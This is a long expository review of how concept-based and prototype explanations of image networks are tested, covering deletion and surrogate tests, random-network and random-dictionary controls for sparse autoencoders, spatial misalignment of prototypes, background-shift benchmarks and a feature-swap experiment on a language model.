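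This warning is reasonable but not a strict rule, since several weak clues can add up to a strong one. If five independent clues are each right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 84 percent of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms quite well from poor detectors of toilets and showers. The detectors' names would still be doubtful, because a poor detector of toilets has low precision, low recall or both.

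Finally, the team tested how many concepts people can handle by showing photos to 125 participants recruited online and asking which concepts on a list were present. With 8 concepts on the list, people found 72 percent of those in the photo and took about 17 seconds. With 32, they found 57 percent and took 46 seconds. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82 percent preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64. Participants also tried to pick the network's output from four classes. They were right 63 to 65 percent of the time with concept explanations, depending on the number of concepts, and 60 percent with plain example photos. This difference is small given how much individual results varied.

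## Testing whether concepts account for the network's output

Even when a feature is named correctly, the network may not use it for a decision, and the listed concepts may not account for the whole output. To test whether the network uses the concepts, researchers mainly delete them and see how the output changes. To test whether the concepts account for the whole output, researchers try to rebuild it from the concepts alone. Both tests give a score even to a meaningless explanation, so we also need to compare the scores with those of random concepts.

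### How a deletion test works

A deletion test starts from an explanation that ranks concepts by importance. The researcher removes the highest-ranked concept, runs the network and records the output, then removes the next concept as well, and continues down the list. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly.

Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 2 and 1 points to a logit of 6, and their effects add up. Deleting them from largest to smallest gives logits of 6, 3, 1 and 0, while the reverse order gives 6, 5, 3 and 0. A common summary is the area under the curve of these values, which is roughly their average. The average is 2.5 when the largest concept is deleted first and 3.5 in the reverse order, so a lower area indicates a better ranking.

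The score depends only on the order of the three concepts, so an explanation that gave them importances of 50, 2 and 1 would produce the same curve as the correct one.

The researcher also has to decide where to remove a concept and what to replace it with. Kumar and Ahuja sorted earlier tests by these choices. Besides MCD and CRAFT, they cover ACE, which clusters image segments by their activations; CDISCO, which finds directions using a matrix decomposition closely related to PCA; and HU-MCD, a version of MCD that works on image segments.

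| Test | Removes the concept from | Replacement | Output recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Pixels | Content that a program fills in | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | A mask that makes the network ignore the region | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Pixels | Grey | Number of classes that lose over 80 percent accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Weights | Zero | Accuracy |
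| CRAFT | Concept amounts | Zero | Logit of the class |

Deleting pixels requires a map of where the concept is, so a poor map can make an important concept look unimportant. Deleting weights changes the network for every image. Setting a concept's amount to zero requires no map, but the later layers then process an activation vector rebuilt from the remaining concepts. Since nearly every method came with its own test, scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

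### FaCT's deletion results

Since FaCT's exact contributions don't predict the effect of a deletion, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues checked whether the concepts with the largest contributions also have the largest effects. On eight test images from each of 50 random ImageNet classes, they deleted concepts in order of FaCT's contributions, then repeated the test with concepts ranked by saliency (a gradient-based measure) and by Sobol index. All three rankings used the same dictionary at the same layer, so only the importance scores differed.

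Ranking by contribution made the top logit and overall accuracy fall most steeply in both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Its advantage was largest at the earlier layers. The rankings were closer near the output, perhaps because less computation remains there that could make the effect of a deletion differ from what a gradient predicts.

The comparison put the Sobol indices at a disadvantage, because estimating them requires running the network on many random combinations of concepts. CRAFT uses 32 sets of combinations for its few concepts per class. With more than 8,000 concepts, the comparison used only four sets, and even those required over 32,000 runs per image. So FaCT's contributions rank concepts better than the Sobol indices that are practical to compute for a large dictionary, but a more precise estimate might do better.

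At an early layer, accuracy collapsed after the team deleted only a few concepts, all of which are active on every image. The contributions correctly ranked these concepts highly, since the network fails without them. But an explanation can therefore score well on this test by listing concepts that aren't specific to any particular photo. When the team repeated the test without deleting these concepts, the sudden collapse disappeared and FaCT's ranking still did best. This second result is the better evidence that the ranking identifies concepts relevant to individual images.

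### Comparing with random deletions

A steep curve is stronger evidence if deleting random concepts has little effect. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* includes this control for EZPC, a method that splits CLIP's score for how well a photo matches a class name into a sum over thousands of concepts, each a phrase. On 5,000 photos from 100 ImageNet classes, removing the most important concept changed the predicted class in 5.9 percent of cases. Removing the top ten changed it in 16.9 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for ten random concepts. The paper concludes that CLIP causally uses these concepts.

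That conclusion is too strong, because the test never reruns CLIP. It subtracts terms from EZPC's sum, and subtracting the ten largest terms always lowers a sum more than subtracting any other ten. A sum over meaningless directions would behave the same way. EZPC's sum also only approximates CLIP's score. The two agreed on the top class for 92.9 percent of photos with the 100 classes, but for only 72.4 percent with all 1,000.

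The concepts' names are also uncertain. EZPC starts with CLIP's own directions for the phrases and then trains them. Accuracy was close to zero without training. After training, the average cosine similarity between a phrase's old and new directions was 0.65, or an angle of about 49 degrees. The deletion test would give the same result even if the new directions no longer matched the phrases at all.

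### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use. Their first objection is that setting a concept to zero may not remove it, or may remove other things too. A grey patch over a wheel can still have the outline of a wheel. The same happens inside a network when feature vectors overlap. Suppose "wheel" has the feature vector (1, 0), "tyre" has (0.6, 0.8), and a photo contains one unit of each. The activation vector is (1.6, 0.8). Deleting "wheel" leaves (0.6, 0.8), so a later layer that reads the first neuron still receives more than a third of the original signal. One could instead average the output over realistic values of the deleted concept, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many concepts.

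The other objection is that a deletion can produce inputs or activations unlike any in the network's training. A non-linear network may respond to these unpredictably, so a logit may fall even if the network did not rely on what was deleted. Kumar and Ahuja point to an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. Explanation methods that relied on such inputs then missed the model's dependence on features it was not supposed to use.

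The first objection is much weaker when the concepts are part of the forward pass, as in FaCT. The later layers receive only what the autoencoder rebuilds from its dictionary entries, so setting an entry to zero removes that entry's vector completely. Zero is also an ordinary value for an entry, since usually at most 32 of the thousands of entries are active at each position. However, a single entry may cover only part of the concept a person has in mind. If three entries respond to wheels and one is deleted, the other two still give the network plenty of evidence for a wheel.

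The second objection still applies to FaCT. Individual entries are often zero, but the network may never have processed the combination left after several deletions. This is clearest for concepts that are active on every image, because deleting them gives the later layers a kind of input they have never processed. This may explain part of the collapse in accuracy. The beginning of a deletion curve is therefore more trustworthy than its end, and the rerun with protected concepts is more trustworthy than the original.

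The second objection does not apply to the logits of a linear last layer. Removing a term that contributes 2 points lowers the logit by 2, however unusual the remaining activations are. But the deletion test then adds no information beyond the terms themselves. In QPM, for example, the explanation already shows the effect of deleting a feature.

Deletion is still useful when features always appear together, as wheels and headlights do in the earlier example. Deleting the wheel feature would show that the explanation is wrong, which comparing logits on unaltered photos can't do.

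### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

A surrogate test leaves the input unchanged, computes an output from the explanation, and compares that output with the network's own. The main choice is how to compute the output from the concepts.

ICE's test uses the rest of the original network as the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the concept amounts, ran the remaining layers on them, and computed two numbers. One is the share of images on which the predicted class stays the same. The other is the relative error of the true class's logit:

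relative error = Σ |original logit − rebuilt logit| / Σ |original logit|

If two images have logits of 10 and 6, and the rebuilt logits are 9 and 7, the relative error is 2/16, or 12.5 percent. Neither number depends on the other classes' logits, except when one of them exceeds the logit of the class the network originally predicted. The calculation doesn't use the importance scores shown next to the concepts.

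Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test that learns part of the surrogate. Their method, ConceptSHAP, scores each concept by the dot product of its vector with the activations, and sets low scores to zero. A small network with 500 hidden units then learns to turn the concept scores back into activations, and the original later layers classify the result. The completeness score is

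completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance)

With 100 equally common classes, random guessing is right 1 percent of the time. If the original network is right 81 percent of the time and the version based on concepts is right 61 percent of the time, completeness is (61 − 1)/(81 − 1), or 0.75.

One reason to score a whole set of concepts is that some predict the output only in combination, and a method that measures the effect of one concept at a time can miss this. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its concepts are present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, knowing all but one of them predicts the output no better than guessing. Completeness is therefore 0 with one concept missing and 1 with all of them.

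ConceptSHAP also divides the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, an idea from game theory. A concept's importance is the average increase in completeness from adding it, over all possible orders of adding the concepts. With two concepts in the example above, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each gets an importance of 0.5.

This completeness score compares accuracies, so it can be perfect even when the two versions make different decisions. If both are right on 80 percent of images but fail on different ones, they disagree on 40 percent of all images, yet completeness is 1. The learned network is another weakness because it may use information in the concept scores that a person reading the explanation could not find, like the classifier that identified four bird species from one "red wing" score.

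### SURF: a surrogate a reader could compute

Kumar and Ahuja's own test, SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), follows their demand for a surrogate as simple as the calculation a reader would do. For each class, it multiplies every concept's amount by its importance and adds up the results:

ŷ = Σ (importance × amount)

A network's last layer can be described exactly with one concept per class. The concept's direction is the direction of the class weights, and its importance is their length. For example, if a class has the weights (3, 4), their length is 5 and their direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (2, 1) has a component of 2 along that direction, and multiplying by 5 gives 10, the same as the dot product 3 × 2 + 4 × 1. SURF allows several concepts per class and requires no training.

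It measures two errors. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the real and rebuilt logits over all images and classes. The probability error for one image is

½ Σ (over classes) |p − p̂|

Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both choose the first class with the same confidence, so comparing only the top class shows no error. The probability error is ½ × (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of the probability is on the wrong class.

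The error in the logits and the error in the probabilities complement each other. Logits have no fixed scale, so it is hard to say whether an average error of 2 is large, and adding 5 to every logit produces an error of 5 without changing any probability. Probabilities range from 0 to 1, but they mostly reflect the leading class, so large errors in the logits of unlikely classes barely change them.

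### Testing the tests with random explanations

Kumar and Ahuja then checked whether each surrogate test gives worse scores to worse explanations. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 object classes in Caltech-101. Their perfect explanation was the last layer itself, with one concept per class. To make it worse, they first replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, then also replaced the feature vectors with random directions. The table shows how often the surrogate chose the same class as the network, with the probability error in brackets.

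| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0% (0.865) | 9.0% (0.865) | 97.6% (0.125) |
| ICE | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 3.3% (0.882) |
| SURF | 100% (0) | 97.5% (0.862) | 1.3% (0.883) |

ICE's test detects random directions but not random importances, because it never uses the importances. It can therefore show that a set of concepts preserves the information the network needs, but a reader who relies on the displayed importances needs another test.

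ConceptSHAP's surrogate gives random concepts a far better score than perfect ones. This can happen because each class's random score still tends to have a typical value on images of that class, and a flexible surrogate can learn these values. The 9.0 percent for perfect concepts is harder to explain. Their scores are the logits up to a constant factor and the bias, so a good solution exists, but training failed to find it. According to Kumar and Ahuja's supplement, the surrogate also saw only one concept when computing each class's logit, whereas Yeh and colleagues designed theirs to use all the concepts together. The experiment is good evidence that a learned surrogate can give meaningless concepts good scores, but it doesn't measure how well the original completeness score works under its intended conditions.

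SURF ranks the three explanations correctly. Random importances hardly change which class is predicted as the top one, but they raise the probability error almost to the level of a completely random explanation. Much of this increase may come from the scale of the logits. If random importances make all the logits too small, the probabilities become nearly equal even when the classes are in the right order. For example, dividing logits of 6, 1 and 0 by ten keeps their order but lowers the probability of the first class from 0.99 to 0.46, which gives a probability error of 0.53.

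### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven ways of extracting concepts from the same ResNet-50. Each method could use five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder had the same total, 505, in one dictionary shared across classes, with five entries active at a time.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2 |
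| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2 |

Five of the seven methods chose the same top class as the network at least 90 percent of the time, but their probability errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.878. So agreement on the top class is a poor measure of how well an explanation accounts for the whole output. Even the sparse autoencoder put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network.

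CRAFT's probability error is practically the same as that of the completely random explanation, 0.883, but it agreed with the network on the top class 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for the random explanation. Its concepts must therefore contain a lot of relevant information. The problem is probably the importances, because CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which measure variance, lie between 0 and 1, and were not designed to be multiplied by amounts to give a logit. SURF is right that a reader can't reconstruct the output this way, but the result doesn't show that the concepts themselves are no better than random.

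ConceptSHAP was also at a disadvantage. It learns concepts for all classes jointly, so the team had it find 100 and kept the five most important for each class. If the concepts only work as a set, as in the example with odd numbers, discarding some could make the rest much less useful.

The ranking depends partly on the task. For a network that recognises about 40 facial attributes, such as glasses, MCD had a logit error of 2.83 and predicted 96.6 percent of the attributes correctly, compared with 3.16 and 81.9 percent for the sparse autoencoder. CRAFT predicted only 19.6 percent correctly, far below guessing. This may be because its amounts and importances are never negative, so their sum can rarely indicate that an attribute is absent. For a network that estimates a person's age, the sparse autoencoder's output differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average.

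The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors with two other networks on the Caltech images, but by varying margins. Kumar and Ahuja report that its probability error was 0.226 with InceptionV3 and 0.567 with VGG11, an older design. With VGG11, it also matched the network's top class on only 62.4 percent of images, compared with 93.7 percent for ICE.

### Why concepts from one class fail on another

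The five methods other than ConceptSHAP and the sparse autoencoder find separate concepts for each class, using only that class's images. SURF needs every class's logit on every image, so the concepts for "bus" must also account for the low "bus" score of a parrot photo.

Suppose one neuron responds to wheels and another to feathers, and their weights for "bus" are 1 and −1. No bus has feathers, so a dictionary computed from photos of buses needs only the vector (1, 0), with an importance of 1. For a bus photo with activations (3, 0), the real logit and the surrogate's logit are both 3. For a photo of a parrot riding a bicycle, with activations (2, 4), the real logit is −2, but the surrogate gives 2. The wheel concept is correct, but the explanation omits the fact that feathers lower the logit for "bus".

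A dictionary computed from all classes could include feathers, because some of the images would contain them. This probably helps explain the sparse autoencoder's lead. MCD and HU-MCD are limited to one class's images too, but their concepts are subspaces of several dimensions, so five of them can capture more of the network's activity than five single directions. ICE and CRAFT also compute amounts by a non-linear procedure, which makes their results on unfamiliar images worse.

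Kumar and Ahuja left MCD's leftover term out of its score because nobody can interpret it. The error of 0.426 therefore measures how much of the output the concepts a reader sees fail to account for. The method's sum is still exact, because it includes the leftover term.

Whether errors on other classes matter depends on what the explanation is for. Errors in the "parrot" logit may not matter to someone who wants to know which parts of a bus raised its score. But an explanation of why the network chose "bus" over "truck" has to get both logits right on the same photo.

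Adding concepts doesn't reliably solve the problem. As the number of concepts grew, ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD did better than MCD with few concepts but worse with many, although the paper that introduced it had reported a general advantage based on a deletion test.

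### What a good SURF score leaves open

SURF works only at the last layer, where a fixed weighted sum can reproduce the logits. At earlier layers, a concept's effect can depend on which other concepts are present. FaCT's sums are exact even at those layers, but their weights change from image to image, so a surrogate with fixed importances would misestimate the concepts' contributions.

The limit of five concepts per output keeps the comparison fair but also affects the ranking, as the reversal between MCD and HU-MCD shows. A linear reader is a reasonable standard for an explanation that lists concepts and their importances, but people could also follow a simple rule such as "a beak, but only if there are no wheels". SURF would penalise an explanation that used such rules, even if people understood it and it matched the network.

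For shared features, the more serious limitation is that SURF's perfect explanation consists of one class detector per class, which gives zero error but is circular. The sparse autoencoder's 505 entries could also include many class detectors, since it has five entries for each class. Testing shared features would require combining SURF with a measure of how many classes use each concept and a check on the concepts' names.

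### Autoencoders trained on untrained networks

Just as researchers can test a surrogate against a random explanation, they can test the scores used to judge dictionaries on a random network. If a score is as high for a network that has learned nothing as for a trained one, it can't be evidence that the dictionary found something learned. The most extensive controls of this kind so far come from language models.

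Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. To score an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary, they had a language model write a description of it from passages that activated it. The model then used only that description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the entry.

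The scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially for the larger models. They fell almost to chance only when the team gave each word a new random input vector every time it occurred. Giving a word the same vector each time thus seems to be enough for a high score. A random network preserves much of the structure of its input, so an entry can respond reliably to one word even if the network has learned nothing about language.

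Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in what the entries respond to. They measured how widely an entry's activation is spread over different words, using the entropy formula that FaCT applies to classes. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where entries tended to respond to more varied words. In the random models, it stayed low because most entries responded to only one or a few words.

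This result means that a high average score doesn't prove the dictionary has captured something the network learned. Dictionaries from trained networks may still be meaningful, and the description of an entry that responds to one word may be correct whether or not the network is trained. Trained and random networks do differ in some cases. Heap and colleagues cite one study of chess-playing models and another of single-layer language models.

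An untrained image network would presumably also pass on simple properties such as colours and edges, so a "yellow" feature in an early layer is weaker evidence of learning than a "wheel" feature near the output, even if people rate both as equally clear.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation vector had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 feature vectors from a set of 3,200. The autoencoders' dictionary size and number of active entries matched the data.

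When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder each captured about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent. One of the other types captured about 67 percent of the variance in that case but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

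Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features. But the figure of 7 to 9 percent doesn't apply to FaCT or the autoencoder in the SURF benchmark, because both use TopK. The finding that even TopK missed most of the rare features is more relevant to them.

The team then turned to Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and trained three restricted autoencoders. One had random feature vectors that stayed fixed. Another had a random encoder, which largely fixes when each entry becomes active. In the third, the feature vectors could move, but only as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points was at least 0.8. The team summarises the results as follows, with 1 as the best possible value:

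| Score | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance captured | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fit of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting labelled properties from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for claims about what the model uses, because it involves changing the model's behaviour. Full training brought no advantage there either, so steering a model successfully through a dictionary doesn't show that the dictionary's directions are the model's own features.

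However, these controls are less random than they sound, because each one still trains the parts that aren't fixed. The restriction in the third also leaves considerable room for learning. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random vector r is almost perpendicular to any given feature f. The vector 0.8r + 0.6f meets the restriction and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with f, so an entry that stays "near" its random start can still become a fairly good detector. When such a dictionary scores as well as a fully trained one, the scores are too coarse to distinguish them, but this doesn't show that training has found nothing.

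If a dictionary clearly beat these controls, that would show that learning its directions improves the score. Showing that the network depends on those directions would still require a deletion test. The SURF benchmark has no such control. Its random explanation had one concept per class and random importances, whereas the sparse autoencoder had 505 trained entries. Comparing the trained autoencoder with one that has 505 fixed random directions, but is otherwise trained the same way, would show how much of its lead comes from the directions it learned.

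## Testing concepts by changing images and by asking people to predict the model

If a feature detects a bird's red eye, recolouring the eye should stop the feature responding, and replacing the background should leave its response unchanged. Either prediction can fail, so this test can expose a wrong name even when the network's sums are exact. *This looks like what?* (2025), an overview of open problems with prototype networks, suggests changing a photo, for example its colours, and checking whether the feature still responds. Prototype networks suit such tests because their explanations point to a specific place in the photo. Asking a vision-language model to describe the feature is easier, but the description only reflects what that model recognises in the picture.

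### How prototype networks classify

Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet in 2019. A convolutional network turns the photo into a grid of activation vectors, one per patch, and ProtoPNet compares each of them with a set of learned prototypes, which are points in the same space. If d is the distance between a patch and a prototype, then

similarity = log( (d + 1) / (d + ε) )

where ε is a tiny constant. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 0.7 at a distance of 1, 4.6 at a distance of 0.01, and 9.2 if the two points coincide. A prototype's score is its highest similarity anywhere in the photo, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of the scores. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others.

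Near the end of training, ProtoPNet moves every prototype to the closest patch from the training photos of its class. A user can then view the prototype as a picture and read the explanation as "this patch looks like that patch". To mark the patch in a new photo, ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarities to the photo's size and draws a box around the highest values, for example the top 10 percent.

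Each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class, so it is closer to a class detector than to a shared feature. Later versions share prototypes across classes. ProtoPShare merges prototypes that have similar meanings, ProtoPool learns which classes should use each prototype from a common pool, and PIP-Net has one set of prototypes for all classes.

### Similarities that people do not recognise

A ProtoPNet explanation makes sense only if patches that the network treats as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) presents counterexamples in both directions.

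In the first experiment, they took bird photos that ProtoPNet classified correctly and chose a prototype it had matched to a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would move the match elsewhere. No pixel changed by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3 percent, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the "head" prototype then matched the bird's stomach even better than it had matched the head. The network still classified the altered photos correctly, even though its explanation no longer made sense.

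This is a worst case, because the team searched for the most harmful change, and such searches can find changes that mislead most neural networks. Their second experiment is more worrying because it needs no search. They saved the training photos of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which could happen by accident if a dataset combines photos from different sources. After training, they compared the model's results on compressed and original versions of test photos of those species. The two versions look nearly the same, but the best-matching prototype's similarity dropped sharply on the originals, and accuracy fell too. The prototypes had come to depend on traces of the compression, while the explanation still showed a picture of a bird part.

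Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They tried two remedies, training on adversarially altered photos and augmenting the training data. Both made the similarities more robust but lowered accuracy.

### Prototypes that respond to regions outside the box

Each activation vector in a late layer depends on a large area of the photo, often much larger than the box shown, so a box around the head can wrongly suggest that the similarity comes only from the head. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. Four of the six team members had also designed ProtoPShare and ProtoPool, so the benchmark is partly the designers' response to such criticism.

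For each CUB test photo, they took the prototype with the highest score and searched for changes that would lower it, altering only pixels outside the box. They then measured how far the box moved and how much the score fell:

location change = 1 − (area in both boxes) / (area in at least one box)

activation change = (old score − new score) / old score

If the score falls from 4 to 1, the activation change is 0.75. If the new box is the same size as the old one and covers half of it, the location change is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Both would be zero if the prototype used only what is inside its box. The team also counted how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original one and measured how far accuracy fell.

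All four models tested had the problem. ProtoPNet did worst on every measure except location change. TesNet, a version that measures similarity by projecting patches onto the prototypes instead of by distance, did best. These are again worst cases, so a prototype that barely depends on the background in ordinary photos could still score poorly.

To fix this, Sacha and colleagues run each training photo through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box masked, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training photos. Together, these changes improved all four models, especially ProtoPNet, but the second pass made training about 40 percent slower. A prototype that depends only on its box could still respond to the wrong property within it, such as the shape of the head instead of the red eye.

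Sharing prototypes doesn't remove the problem by itself. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) finds that ProtoPNet's prototypes depend on wider regions than PIP-Net's, and that the locations of ProtoPool's prototypes are unstable. A shared prototype may also combine two unrelated concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a method for splitting such prototypes. The method finds prototypes whose matching patches form separate clusters, copies each one along with its class weights, and trains each copy to respond to one cluster.

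### Removing a part that the explanation credits

The problem could be worse in vision transformers, where a step called self-attention lets every patch exchange information with every other. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested six transformer-based classifiers that explain their output by regions of the photo. They replaced a region's pixels with the average colour and measured how much evidence the model still assigned to that region. They also ran each region through the network without the other patches, first with the original weights and then after retraining the last layers on regions isolated in this way. The table gives some of the results on CUB, along with those of their own model, IsoPartFormer, which processes every part separately. All columns except the last are percentages.

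| Model | Original accuracy | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained | Evidence left after removal | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 83.7 | 0.17 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 66.0 | 0.34 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 11.6 | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 (with full attention) | – | 91.9 | 5.9 | 0.94 |

ProtoPNet thus kept 84 percent of the evidence for a part that was no longer in the picture. Across the five part and prototype models, the figure ranged from 62 to 108 percent, depending on the model and on whether the team hid the part with the average colour, blur or noise. Some of this evidence could come from the outline of the patch, but IsoPartFormer, which can get it only from the outline, kept just 6 percent with the average colour and 19 percent with blur. Most of the evidence must therefore have come from the rest of the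 photo.

The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, since a network that has never processed a part alone may fail simply because the input is unfamiliar. PDiscoFormer lost 33 points at first, but retraining brought it within 4 points of its original accuracy, so the parts contained nearly enough information. ProtoPNet was still 29 points below its original accuracy after retraining.

The last column shows whether the contribution that a model assigns to a part predicts how much the output changes when someone removes the part. IsoPartFormer does far better than the others on this. SOP's evidence mostly disappears along with the region, but its contributions hardly predict the effect of the removal, so taking evidence from the right region isn't enough to make an explanation predictive. SOP's contributions might predict poorly because it chooses new groups of features for every image, so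 removing one region also changes the groups.

IsoPartFormer's logit is the sum of one term for each part and one for each pair of parts, and Tomczyk and colleagues confirmed that the parts don't affect each other's terms. When they replaced a part with the same part from a bird of another species, the terms of the other parts changed by at most 0.044. But the classes in this model share regions, not properties. The model compares each region with a separate prototype for every species, so a reader can learn from an explanation that the head resembles a cliff swallow's head, but not that it has a pale forehead.

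Researchers can remove parts more cleanly from synthetic pictures than from photos. In 2023, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds with removable parts. Tomczyk and colleagues note that this lets researchers check the importance of a part against a known answer. For example, if removing the beak lowers a logit by 3 and removing the feet lowers it by 1, an explanation that ranks the feet above the beak is wrong. However, a network may use different features for simple artificial birds than for photos.

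### Changing the background: TravelingBirds

The TravelingBirds dataset puts the birds from CUB on new backgrounds. In the training photos, each species always appears in front of the same type of scene, so all the cardinals might be on a beach. In the test photos, the scenes are random, so a network that learned to recognise beaches instead of cardinals will fail the test.

Norrenbrock and colleagues compared their models on both datasets, using ResNet-50 and averaging over five runs. The table shows the percentage of test photos that each model classified correctly.

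| Model | CUB | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 86.7 | 39.4 |
| Sparse layer, no retraining | 77.7 | 36.0 |
| Concept bottleneck, trained jointly | 82.2 | 36.9 |
| SLDD-Model | 85.7 | 64.1 |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 67.3 |

The SLDD-Model and Q-SENN clearly depend less on the background than the dense network. A sparse last layer alone doesn't help, so the gain must come from retraining the features to fit that layer. The team suggests that a model with so few features and weights can't store every link between a species and a scene. Consistent with this, making Q-SENN sparser raised its accuracy on TravelingBirds but lowered it on ordinary photos.

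The gain depends heavily on the network and the photos. With Inception V3, the dense network scored 47.9 percent, Q-SENN 50.5 and the SLDD-Model 51.9. Cropping the photos to the bird also matters, because it removes much of the misleading background. In the experiments for QPM, which used smaller images, Norrenbrock and colleagues found that cropping raised the dense network from 33.8 to 59.5 percent and QPM from 64.7 to 75.7, which roughly halved the gap between them. Without cropping, setting the solver to favour features that respond near the centre of the image raised QPM's accuracy from 64.7 to 68.9 percent.

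These results don't show that any feature has the right name, because the test measures only accuracy, which would be the same if the features called "red eye" and "long tail" swapped names. A feature can also ignore the background without being a general concept. For example, a detector that responds to a whole cardinal is unaffected by a change of scene. PIP-Net's features mostly each detect a single species, yet it scored 74.0 percent on the cropped photos, almost as high as QPM.

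The bottleneck shows the opposite problem. Its developers trained it to predict named attributes, but it did worse than the dense network. One likely reason is that every training photo of a species had the same scene, so the scene predicted the attributes as well as the bird did. A "red wing" score could depend partly on the presence of a beach and still match the labels on all the training photos.

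### What the Doberman photo is worth

QPM labelled a Doberman as a Rottweiler in a photo where the dog's head was out of view. Norrenbrock and colleagues present this error as predictable from the explanation.

The four shared features cancel, so the photo only tests whether the two remaining features respond to heads. If they do, both should be near zero in this photo, and the choice between the breeds should be close to a coin toss. The explanation therefore predicts frequent errors on such photos, but not an error on any particular one.

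How much the error supports the name "head" depends on how likely the error would be if the name were wrong. Suppose the two features respond to the overall shape of the dog, and hiding the head still causes errors on a quarter of the photos. If we pick one such photo at random and the model gets it wrong, the odds in favour of "head" double, because the chance of an error is 50 percent if the name is right and 25 percent if the features respond to shape. With 10 errors on 20 random photos, the odds would rise about 18-fold.

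But the team selected the published photo, so it should less than double the odds that the name is right. A stronger test would use many photos that the model classifies correctly, covering the head in one copy of each and an equally large part of the body in another. If the name is right, the head features' activation should fall in the first copy and stay about the same in the second, and confusion between the two breeds should increase mainly in the first.

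### Changing one feature in a language model

One can also change a feature directly while keeping the input fixed. If the feature stands for one concept, only that concept should change in the output. A simpler version deletes a concept's score and measures how far the output falls. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, instead swapped one concept for another in a language model and checked whether everything else stayed the same.

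Overlapping feature vectors are the main obstacle. If two features have unit-length vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.1, and each is read along its own vector, adding 200 units of the first also raises the second by 20. The team's sparse autoencoder has 65,536 features for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. A known lower bound implies that the typical overlap between two of these features is at least 0.02, so adding 200 units of one would shift a typical other feature by about 4.

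To get close to this limit, they retrained the autoencoder with a penalty on overlap, inserted it halfway through the model, and fine-tuned the model around it on maths problems. They found 12 features that each seemed to represent a male first name. They put each of the 12 names into each of 30 word problems about men and replaced the name's feature with each of the other 11 in turn, which gave 3,960 cases.

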